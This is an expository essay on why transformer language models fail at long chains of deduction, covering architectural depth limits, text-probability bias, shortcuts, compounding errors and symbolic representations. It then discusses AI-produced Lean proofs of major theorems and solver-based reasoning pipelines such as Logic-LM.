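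If each layer of a transformer applies one round of rules, a proof of depth 10 needs at least ten layers. For example, with the fact A and the rules "if A then B" and "if A and B then C", the first layer can apply only the first rule, because B has not been established yet. C can be derived only in a later layer. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer layers for chains in which every rule has one condition. Given rules that lead from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, one layer could merge neighbouring rules into "if A then C" and "if C then E", and the next could merge those into "if A then E". The number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of the depth. This method breaks down for rules with several conditions, because the number of merged rules can grow exponentially.

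Complexity theory puts a general limit on such methods. An ordinary computer can carry out deduction from if-then rules in time proportional to the length of the problem. But this kind of deduction is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and theorists expect that parallel computing cannot drastically speed up any P-complete problem. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is a shallow parallel machine. If the theorists are right, no such transformer can solve every problem of this kind in one pass, however it is trained, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

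A chain of thought lifts the limit because it spreads the work over many passes. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) cites a theorem by Li and colleagues that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the model can, roughly, write down the output of one gate at a time. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

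Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, comparing answers given at once with answers given after writing out steps. Each problem listed facts and rules and asked whether a statement was provable, so guessing scored 50%. When the models had to answer at once, their accuracy fell to chance at depth 2 and beyond on problems whose rules formed a hierarchy, and below 70% beyond depth 2 on problems with randomly drawn rules. When Qwen 3 could write out steps, it stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem at depths up to 6, so it evidently could apply the rules.

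Depth 2 needs only a few layers, so this result does not show that the models had too few. Vompa and Tammet also trained very small transformers on random problems with one to three conditions per rule and made them answer directly. The table gives accuracy at depth 5.

| Layers | Every rule has one condition | One to three conditions | Every rule has three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 67% | 60% |
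| 4 | 92% | 84% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

More layers helped, and they helped most where merging rules is hardest, as the theory predicts. But the 8-layer network, with only about two million parameters, could chain rules at depth 5 without writing out steps, while models more than ten thousand times larger could not do so at depth 2. General training on text had not taught the large models this skill. On hierarchical problems, which the small networks had not trained on, the 8-layer network scored only 69% at depth 5. Networks of up to 128 layers closed the gap between answering directly and writing out steps, but only up to the depth they had trained on.

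Another limit is that a standard language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches a rule it cannot yet use a fact that appears further down. When Vompa and Tammet let every token in the problem draw on every other, accuracy on hierarchical problems of familiar size rose by about 8 points for direct answers and 6 points with written steps. Left-to-right processing probably explains part of the sensitivity to premise order that Saparov and He noticed in PrOntoQA.

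The shortage of layers is a good explanation for the failures on multi-hop questions answered without a chain of thought. It cannot explain why reasoning models that write thousands of tokens still lose track of their reasoning in ProLong, or why a believable conclusion makes a syllogism harder to judge.

### Likely text competes with correct text

"Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system shaped by this task would carry traces of it into every other task. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is in internet text and on how probable the question and the right answer are as pieces of text, even when there is only one right answer and probability doesn't affect which answer is right.

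One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the numbers were 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

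McCoy and colleagues ran eleven tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

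The probability of the answer mattered more than the probability of the input. This fits the explanation well, because a language model generates the answer but not the input.

The effect is weaker in reasoning models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. How common a task was now made little difference. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. How common the task was mattered again on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and the model tended to spend more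 tokens on unlikely answers.

The bias could enter a chain of thought in two ways. The model may drift towards likely words as it writes each step, or it may compare several candidate answers and prefer the one that sounds most natural. Some chains show this preference. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, a set of cipher tests from 2025, reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B repeatedly wrote that their decoding might be wrong because the output "does not make sense in English". R1 still reached the right answer on that task, after a very long chain.

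Of the five explanations, this one best supports Goertzel's diagnosis. It also accounts for content effects and for the trouble models have when a plus sign means subtraction. But most of those models did better with symbols they had hardly ever seen, so the errors come from a familiar continuation competing with the correct one, not from rarity alone.

ProLong has no competition of that kind. Its rules consist of arbitrary names, and "provable" is as ordinary a word as "unprovable", yet accuracy still collapses as the programs grow. The cipher figures are also old. One generation of training removed most of the effect of task frequency, and o1-preview is more than two years behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the 45-point range on ciphers is a poor guide to how large the bias is now.

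### Shortcuts that stop working

Training on right answers rewards any method that produces them, including methods that involve no deduction. In Vompa and Tammet's randomly generated problems, statements that occurred more often among the facts and rules were more likely to be provable (a correlation of 0.43), so a network could score well above chance by counting mentions. Vompa and Tammet cut the correlation to 0.08 by adding near-copies of the problems with the opposite answer. Accuracy on hierarchical problems then rose by 7 to 9 points in networks that learned direct answers and written steps together. Networks that learned only direct answers gained nothing on problems of familiar depth, apparently because they had no other method to use.

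Zhang reviews evidence of the same pattern in large models, including a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that transformers solved multi-step problems mainly when parts of the computation had appeared often in training.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a set of training problems designed to rule out such shortcuts. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties and offers four candidate conclusions. Exactly one follows, so guessing scores 25%. The program that generates the problems builds a complete proof for every candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting one fact or rule or by inserting or removing a "not". The four candidates look equally well supported, and the model has to trace each proof to find which one is intact.

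They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer. They repeated this for different depths and for five logics, from plain if-then rules up to a logic with "and", "not", "or" and "every". In each case, they counted the training steps that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps followed a power law:

steps ∝ depthᵞ

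The exponent γ was 1.05 for plain if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic, so doubling the depth about doubled the training steps needed in the simplest case and multiplied them by about six in the richest. A power law fitted better than exponential growth in every logic. Starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones lowered the exponent for the richest logic to 2.30. If the power law held far beyond depth 14, the deepest tested for the richest logic, problems ten times as deep would take about 400 times as many steps with the ordinary mix of problems. That is a large increase, but under a fixed architectural limit no amount of training would be enough beyond a certain depth.

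The small model scored 40% on problems of depth 28 in the richest logic, which were at least twice as deep as any it had trained on. Of six larger models, only Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, matched it. The other five included GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. A model could score 40% by solving a fifth of the problems and guessing the rest. The larger models were not trained on this kind of problem, were tested on only 30 problems at each depth, and were not among the strongest models of late 2026. The result shows that targeted training can make up for a hundredfold difference in size on one type of task.

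The small trained models could handle problems deeper than those in training, which a store of memorised patterns would not allow. They still failed at greater depths, where a general procedure for following rules would work, given enough space to write. Models trained on the deepest problems stayed above chance until the problems were about three times as deep as those in training, and then they guessed. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long chains of reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the depth at which a model fails changes with its training.

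The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning on problems up to depth 8 raised the model's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49% to 56%, and training up to depth 14 raised it to 60%. When the same model learned by imitating correct written proofs, it reached 97% on ScaleLogic problems up to depth 8, compared with 90% for reinforcement learning, but it became specialized in one format and its benchmark average fell to 24%. Reinforcement learning with random rewards gave no benefit, so the gains came from rewarding correct answers, not from exposure to logic puzzles.

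Shortcuts may explain the answers of models that default to "unprovable" on long ProLong problems, but not GPT-5.5's errors there, which look more like oversights.

### Small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it gets all 22 steps of an argument right 80% of the time, and all 100 steps of a longer one 37% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Goertzel's claim that errors multiply over a long argument.

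Accuracy depends on the total number of steps in a proof rather than its depth. A model that went wrong on one step in 2,000 would complete a 230-step ProLong proof (depth 10) 89% of the time and a 5,600-step proof (depth 22) 6% of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse on a plot of accuracy against depth.

The simple formula also applies only if every error is fatal and never corrected. Suppose the model checks each step, catches nine errors in ten and tries again whenever it finds one. Only about a tenth of the 1% of steps that start out wrong then survive, so the reliability of an accepted step rises from 99% to about 99.9%. An exact check would let no wrong step through and would require about one extra attempt per hundred steps.

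| Steps | No check | Check that catches 9 in 10 errors | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 100% |

The figures in the middle column hold only if the checker makes different mistakes from the writer. If a model misreads a plus sign because of its training, it is likely to misread the sign again when checking its work, and the real figure will be close to the one in the "No check" column.

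Checking whether each step is valid cannot catch valid steps that do not help complete the proof. If a proof involves 22 choices and the model picks a useful rule nine times out of ten, it will avoid a wrong turn only about 10% of the time. Backtracking means returning to an earlier choice and trying another. If the model recognises each wrong turn at once, it needs about 24 single-step attempts on average to finish the proof. If it notices only at the end and has to start over, it needs about ten complete attempts on average. The benefit of backtracking therefore depends on how early the model can tell that a line of reasoning will fail.

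Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check every assertion in 1,768 correct answers from a model that they had trained on problems up to depth 8. Each answer contained about 50 assertions, and 94.6% of all the assertions followed from the premises. If errors were independent, only about 6% of the answers would contain no false statement. Yet all the answers were correct, and in 89% of them the conclusion followed from what the model had already established. Many of the false statements must therefore have been harmless, perhaps because they concerned one of the other three candidates or a line of reasoning that the model later dropped.

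This audit covered only correct answers, so it cannot show how often a false statement led to a wrong answer. But the model answered 88% of all the problems correctly, so one bad step does not usually make everything after it useless.

Evidence on backtracking is less encouraging for the models of early 2025. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 really changed its plan in the middle of a solution, for example by rejecting a candidate answer or switching method, in about 5% of its solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was typically lower in those solutions, but this does not show that changing plan does harm, because models may do it mainly when a problem is hard. Backtracking this rare cannot be the main reason why R1 did better than older models.

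Compounding cannot explain errors on problems with a single step. In ProLong, longer programs lowered accuracy even when the model only had to look up one fact. The error rate per step depends on program length, but the compounding formula treats that rate as given.

### Do the networks lack symbols?

Logic works on symbols in fixed positions. "If P then Q" and "if Q then P" contain the same symbols, and a logic program distinguishes them by the symbols' positions. A neural network represents everything as vectors, and critics have argued since the 1980s that vectors lack this structure. For example, if a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position.

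Zhang presents a recent version of the criticism. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet both gave perfect instructions for comparing decimals, and Claude even compared the same two numbers correctly in a teaching example. Zhang attributes the mistake to the vector for a token such as "9.11", which blends all the contexts in which the token occurs, including software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. He also argues that the feed-forward layers can only approximate exact operations, and that training a model to predict text does not connect describing a method with carrying it out. He expects reasoning models to have the same limits but did not test them, and his analysis deliberately excludes tools and written steps.

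If the critics are right, a network's internal vectors should contain no usable structure of symbols and positions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that they do. One of them, Paul Smolensky, proposed a way of storing symbols in vectors in 1990, called the tensor product representation. It works as follows:

1. Each symbol gets a vector, and so does each position, such as "subject" or "object".
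2. Multiplying every number in a symbol's vector by every number in its position's vector gives a grid of numbers that stands for the symbol in that position.
3. Adding up the grids for all the symbols gives one grid for the whole structure.
4. A fixed linear transformation turns that grid into a vector of whatever size the network uses.

Suppose the letters A, B and C have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3, and the first and second positions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). The result now depends on the order of the letters, and anyone who knows the position vectors can recover each letter.

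The researchers then tested whether ordinary networks that nobody designed this way also store information like this. They fitted a formula of this form to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors for every token of the problem in every layer with the formula's output, and ran the rest of the network as usual. If the network still gave the right answers, the formula had captured what the network needed. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the original on all six tasks.

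Editing gave stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the part of the representation that stood for 3 in its position and added the part for 8. The model then answered −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4, instead of −14. They could also move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

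This makes it hard to maintain that language models have no symbols at all. McCoy and colleagues hold that networks approach a symbol system without quite becoming one. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model assigns to the full stop at its end. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences word for word from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's cleaned-up versions of the same vectors. The original vectors therefore contained the symbolic structure, but with noise that could cause the occasional errors that then compound.

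The experiments used small tasks, and the researchers chose the positions by hand for each one. They studied how the model represents a problem, but not how it computes with that representation. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the syllogisms correctly, and the symbolic replacement performed about as well. The model therefore made mistakes even with a structured representation of the premises, so a lack of symbols cannot be the whole cause. This evidence is compatible with Pei Wang's distinction between a rule that a system stores and a rule that it applies automatically.

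Symbolic structure also does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. In earlier experiments by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often failed when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may create symbolic structure only for combinations that occur in the data. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", looks like a similar failure.

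### Which causes will training remove?

The limit on a single pass comes from the architecture and would apply to a transformer however it was trained. Training determines how much of the available depth a network uses, and Vompa and Tammet's small networks show that general-purpose models use little of it for logic. When a proof needs more than the available depth, a transformer can only handle it by writing out more steps, which takes time and money in proportion to the length of the proof. Writing out the steps makes such proofs possible but does not make the model reliable.

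The bias towards likely text is the cause closest to being inherent in statistical learning, because a language model produces its answers by sampling from learned probabilities. Training can change those probabilities, and short runs of reinforcement learning seem to do mostly this for reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the researchers drew 64 answers per problem from the original model, it could already solve most of them, but less often. Longer training added some new ability. In one run, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

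Rewarding correct answers can also teach models what prediction alone does not. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers that learned to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an even or an odd number of ones, which is hard to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer. Networks trained on next-token prediction and then on reinforcement learning outperformed networks trained only on prediction. Both kinds of network are statistical, so knowing that a model is statistical is not enough to tell how well it can reason.

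Better training problems reduce models' reliance on shortcuts, and ScaleLogic gives an idea of how much training this takes. Every model in that study still guessed beyond some depth. Larger training runs will probably increase that depth, but no result so far shows a network that learned to follow rules regardless of depth, as a short Prolog program does.

A nonzero error rate is the one weakness that more training can reduce but can't guarantee to eliminate. People make errors too, which is why mathematicians check each other's proofs. For long deductions, the practical options are to lower the error rate until it no longer matters for the problem at hand or to add an exact check that rejects wrong steps.

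## How can models that lose long deductions prove hard theorems?

In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved theorems with arguments far longer than the deductions at which models of the same year failed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No single year in that period had more than four. Every step of a proof has to follow from what came before, so these results are the strongest evidence against the claim that language models fail at explicit logic.

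### The main results

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents working in parallel rewrote a simplified version of Wiles's argument in Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. The agents were copies of a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People gave them only occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

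In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, including a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which it had to replace with a different argument.

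Neither project set out to find new mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the result shows what formalisation can now do but adds nothing to mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The projects are still demanding tests of deduction, because Lean requires every step, including those a human author would skip as obvious.

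The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and that a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He tried to write a version for human readers but abandoned it after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

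### How a model and a checker build a proof

In Lean, an author writes definitions, statements and proofs as code. de Moura (2025), Lean's creator, introduces the language with odd numbers, and the example below uses them too. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The theorem is that two odd numbers have an even sum, and this attempt at it fails:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

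theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    ∃ k, m + n = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there is". The two lines that start with "obtain" unpack the assumptions, so that m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The last line proposes a + b as the number k and calls omega, a procedure in Lean for whole-number arithmetic, to confirm that m + n = 2(a + b). Lean rejects the line with the message "omega could not prove the goal". The attempt lost the two 1s. For 3 and 5, a is 1 and b is 2, so the formula gives 6 instead of 8. Lean accepts the proof once the last line reads:

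```
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Now suppose the goal is to prove that the squares of two odd numbers have an even sum. An AI system working with Lean goes through a loop:

1. The model proposes a lemma, a smaller statement that would help. Here it might be that the square of an odd number is odd.
2. It writes the lemma in Lean and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean lets this placeholder through with a warning, so the model can test whether the pieces fit together before it has proved them all.
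3. It replaces the placeholder with a proof and runs Lean.
4. If Lean reports an error, the model reads the message, changes the proof and runs it again.
5. If repairs keep failing, it splits the lemma into smaller ones and starts the loop again for each.
6. Once Lean accepts the lemma, the system stores it, and later proofs can use it by name.

After step 2 the code looks like this:

```
theorem sq_odd (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
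  sorry

theorem sum_sq_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    ∃ k, m * m + n * n = 2 * k :=
  odd_add_odd (m * m) (n * n) (sq_odd m hm) (sq_odd n hn)
```

The last line proves the larger theorem by applying the earlier result to the two squares. Only the lemma about one square is still missing.

The Fermat project ran this loop on Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. The unit of work was a "card", a single theorem statement in a shared graph of dependencies between statements. Before anyone tried to prove a card, other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written. Many repairs were mundane. In one passage of Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent puzzles over several "Ambiguous term" errors until it works out that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has two different things named Gamma. It fixes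 the errors by avoiding the bare name.

### What does the checker contribute?

The checker lets people and agents build on results they have not examined themselves. The final Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have left about 30 of them wrong.

The agents did make elementary errors. On the last day, one approved a lemma based on the assumption that two values must be equal if multiplying them by the same number gives equal results. That fails on a 12-hour clock, where 1 and 7 both double to 2, and the lemma was false for the same reason. Another agent objected, and the first withdrew its approval. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had caught a similar error in its own work. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one.

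Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

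Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, nobody its author had met claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Fermat statement is easier to check because it needs only whole numbers, and a separate program confirmed that it matched a reference version.

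The checker can also have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting an invalid proof of the theorem because of a flaw, since fixed, that affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's team also checked its own proof with nanoda, an independent reimplementation of Lean's core in another programming language, so a wrong step would have to get past both programs.

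### Results that models found in prose

Models have solved some hard problems without a program to reject their mistakes. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial mapping can be reversed. He posted the disproof on social media, and several independent mathematicians verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

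The largest body of such evidence is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 open problems. OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, so most of the proofs relied on prose when they appeared. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. By mid-November there had been no more withdrawals. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and the cause was a sign error. That is a low failure rate for about 200 uncertified proofs, although few people can have refereed all of them in five weeks.

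By Xena's count, the released Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never presented the code as complete.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. Only ten results include the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders cannot rule out that the model used Lean along the way. Experts have closely studied at least one of the prose arguments, a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

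Writing prose and writing Lean can also help each other. Anthropic formalised many of Claude's recent results while the model was still working on them. The model seems to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it would use a numerical simulation. For those results, we cannot tell how much of the discovery is due to the model alone.

Most of these results are general proofs. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many candidates. djbinder found a similar share among the 300 most-discussed problems, where counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the past decade.

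### Why do the same models fail on simpler deductions?

Even the best model was close to guessing on ProLong's longest problems. Each model had to find a whole proof in one response, without tools and usually within 64,000 tokens. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof, which is about three times what ProLong usually allowed for a proof with thousands of goals.

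Repeated attempts help only if there is a reliable way to tell correct attempts from wrong ones. Suppose a model proves a certain lemma 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent and Lean checks each one, the model has a 97% chance of at least one accepted proof after ten tries. Without a check, it would have ten proofs, about seven of them wrong, and no reliable way to pick a correct one.

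The systems also keep each piece of work short. The table compares one answer Axiom's prover gave to the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, with the two large formalisations. The first figure comes from Axiom's published solutions. The Fermat line count leaves out generated boilerplate.

| Proof | Lines of Lean | Theorems, lemmas and other declarations | Lines for each |
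|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025, problem A1 | 652 | 23 | 28 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 10.5 million | 562,500 | 19 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 2.05 million | 21 |

The longest proof is about 66,000 times the length of the shortest, but its pieces are not longer on average. The counts are not strictly comparable, because *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) also includes definitions in its count.

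A stored graph keeps track of what has been proved and what is still open, which models do badly. In ProLong, a model has to remember this itself, whereas a Fermat agent could look up open statements on the Prove2Me platform. The first attempts at Fermat, without Prove2Me, failed in much the same way as models fail in ProLong. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the platform's developers, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. Nobody ran the two set-ups under equal conditions, so the platform may not explain all of the difference, but the difference fits the ProLong results well.

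The method is wasteful. Because agents proved each card in isolation, about two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma, which a human library would state once. Better bookkeeping has made long proofs possible, but it has not given the models a reliable grasp of the whole proof.

### Goertzel's forecast

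Transformer-based models have reached the level of PhD research in mathematics, although Goertzel predicted in 2023 that no variation on transformers would. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 five leading journals had accepted papers with proofs from Axiom's prover, although people wrote the articles. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems (9%), while few doctoral students solve even one such problem.

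Specialists' reactions to the models' solutions make it hard to defend the forecast by saying that research also takes originality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had relied on in his own papers, which replaces a geometric object with one from a different field. The model used it to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. They recombine known ideas, as much good human research does.

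Researchers also choose problems and explain results, and people still did much of that work. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, and the Riemann proof came without a readable explanation. These gaps are not failures of logic.

Goertzel also claimed that language models can only do tasks that have examples on the internet. Proving theorems is such a task, so these results are consistent with his claim in a broad sense. But in that sense the claim doesn't imply a limit on how hard a theorem a model can prove, and no web page contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also predicted that improving such models step by step is not a practical route to human-level general intelligence. That prediction covers much more than mathematics, and these results do not settle it.

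Short-range forecasts have been no more accurate. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before, but it was proved about three months later.

### Is a model with a checker already a hybrid?

Sceptics can reply that a language model with Lean is a hybrid system, so its success supports their side. Under Belle and Marcus's broad definition, this is right. Lean is a symbolic program, and procedures such as omega carry out small deductions on their own. Without Lean, nobody would have reason to trust 17 million unread lines.

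The reply defends Goertzel's position less well, because he also doubts the prospects of systems in which a language model uses other software but stays in control. The Fermat project was such a system. The agents chose what to prove, wrote the statements and found the arguments, while Lean accepted or rejected them and Prove2Me kept the records.

The reply also does not cover proofs that models wrote in prose without Lean, though human experts have closely examined only some of these so far.

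The logic in these hybrids is exact. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, with no strength or confidence attached. In the Fermat project, uncertainty mattered in the planning, where the agents had to judge whether a lemma was probably true and how long its proof would take. They made these judgements in ordinary language and were often far off. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes. An uncertain logic might have produced better estimates, but bad ones did little harm here, because an agent could try a proof and let Lean check it.

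## What is gained when a solver does the deduction?

Lean checks an argument that a person or a model has already found, whereas a solver finds the argument itself by using exact rules to derive what follows from formal statements. In a system built around a solver, the solver does the deduction, so the language model only has to translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal language that the solver can run. This translation is called formalisation.

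### From a text to an answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, described a sequence that many later systems follow:

1. The model reads the problem, a description of the formal language and a few worked examples. It then writes the facts, the rules and the question in that language.
2. A solver derives the answer.
3. If the solver stops with an error, the program sends the faulty code and the error message back to the model, which rewrites the code. This continues until the code runs or the attempts run out.
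4. The model or a fixed rule turns the result back into plain language.

The formal language depends on the problem. Prolog suits chains of if-then rules, while first-order logic can also express "every", "some" and "not" in any combination. Puzzles about order or assignment are written as constraints. In a puzzle about five books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each colour stands for a position from 1 to 5.

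Suppose a hospital's rules are that only people with a badge can open the pharmacy and that everyone on the night shift can open it. Tom is on the night shift, and Ana has a badge. Does Tom have a badge? In first-order logic, the premises are:

```
all x (Opens(x) -> Badge(x)).
all x (Nights(x) -> Opens(x)).
Nights(Tom).
Badge(Ana).
```

Here "all x" means "for every x" and the arrow means "if ... then". Prover9, the first-order prover in Logic-LM, assumes the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction:

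1. Assume that Tom has no badge.
2. Everyone who can open the pharmacy has a badge, so Tom cannot open it.
3. Everyone on the night shift can open it, so Tom is not on the night shift.
4. The third premise puts Tom on the night shift. This is a contradiction, so Tom has a badge.

The answer is "true" if Prover9 refutes the statement's opposite, and "uncertain" if it can refute neither the statement nor its opposite. "Uncertain" is the right answer to whether Ana can open the pharmacy, because holding a badge does not guarantee this under the rules. The search never ends for some first-order problems, so practical systems also need a time limit.

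Now suppose the model mistranslates the first premise as:

```
all x (Badge(x) -> Opens(x)).
```

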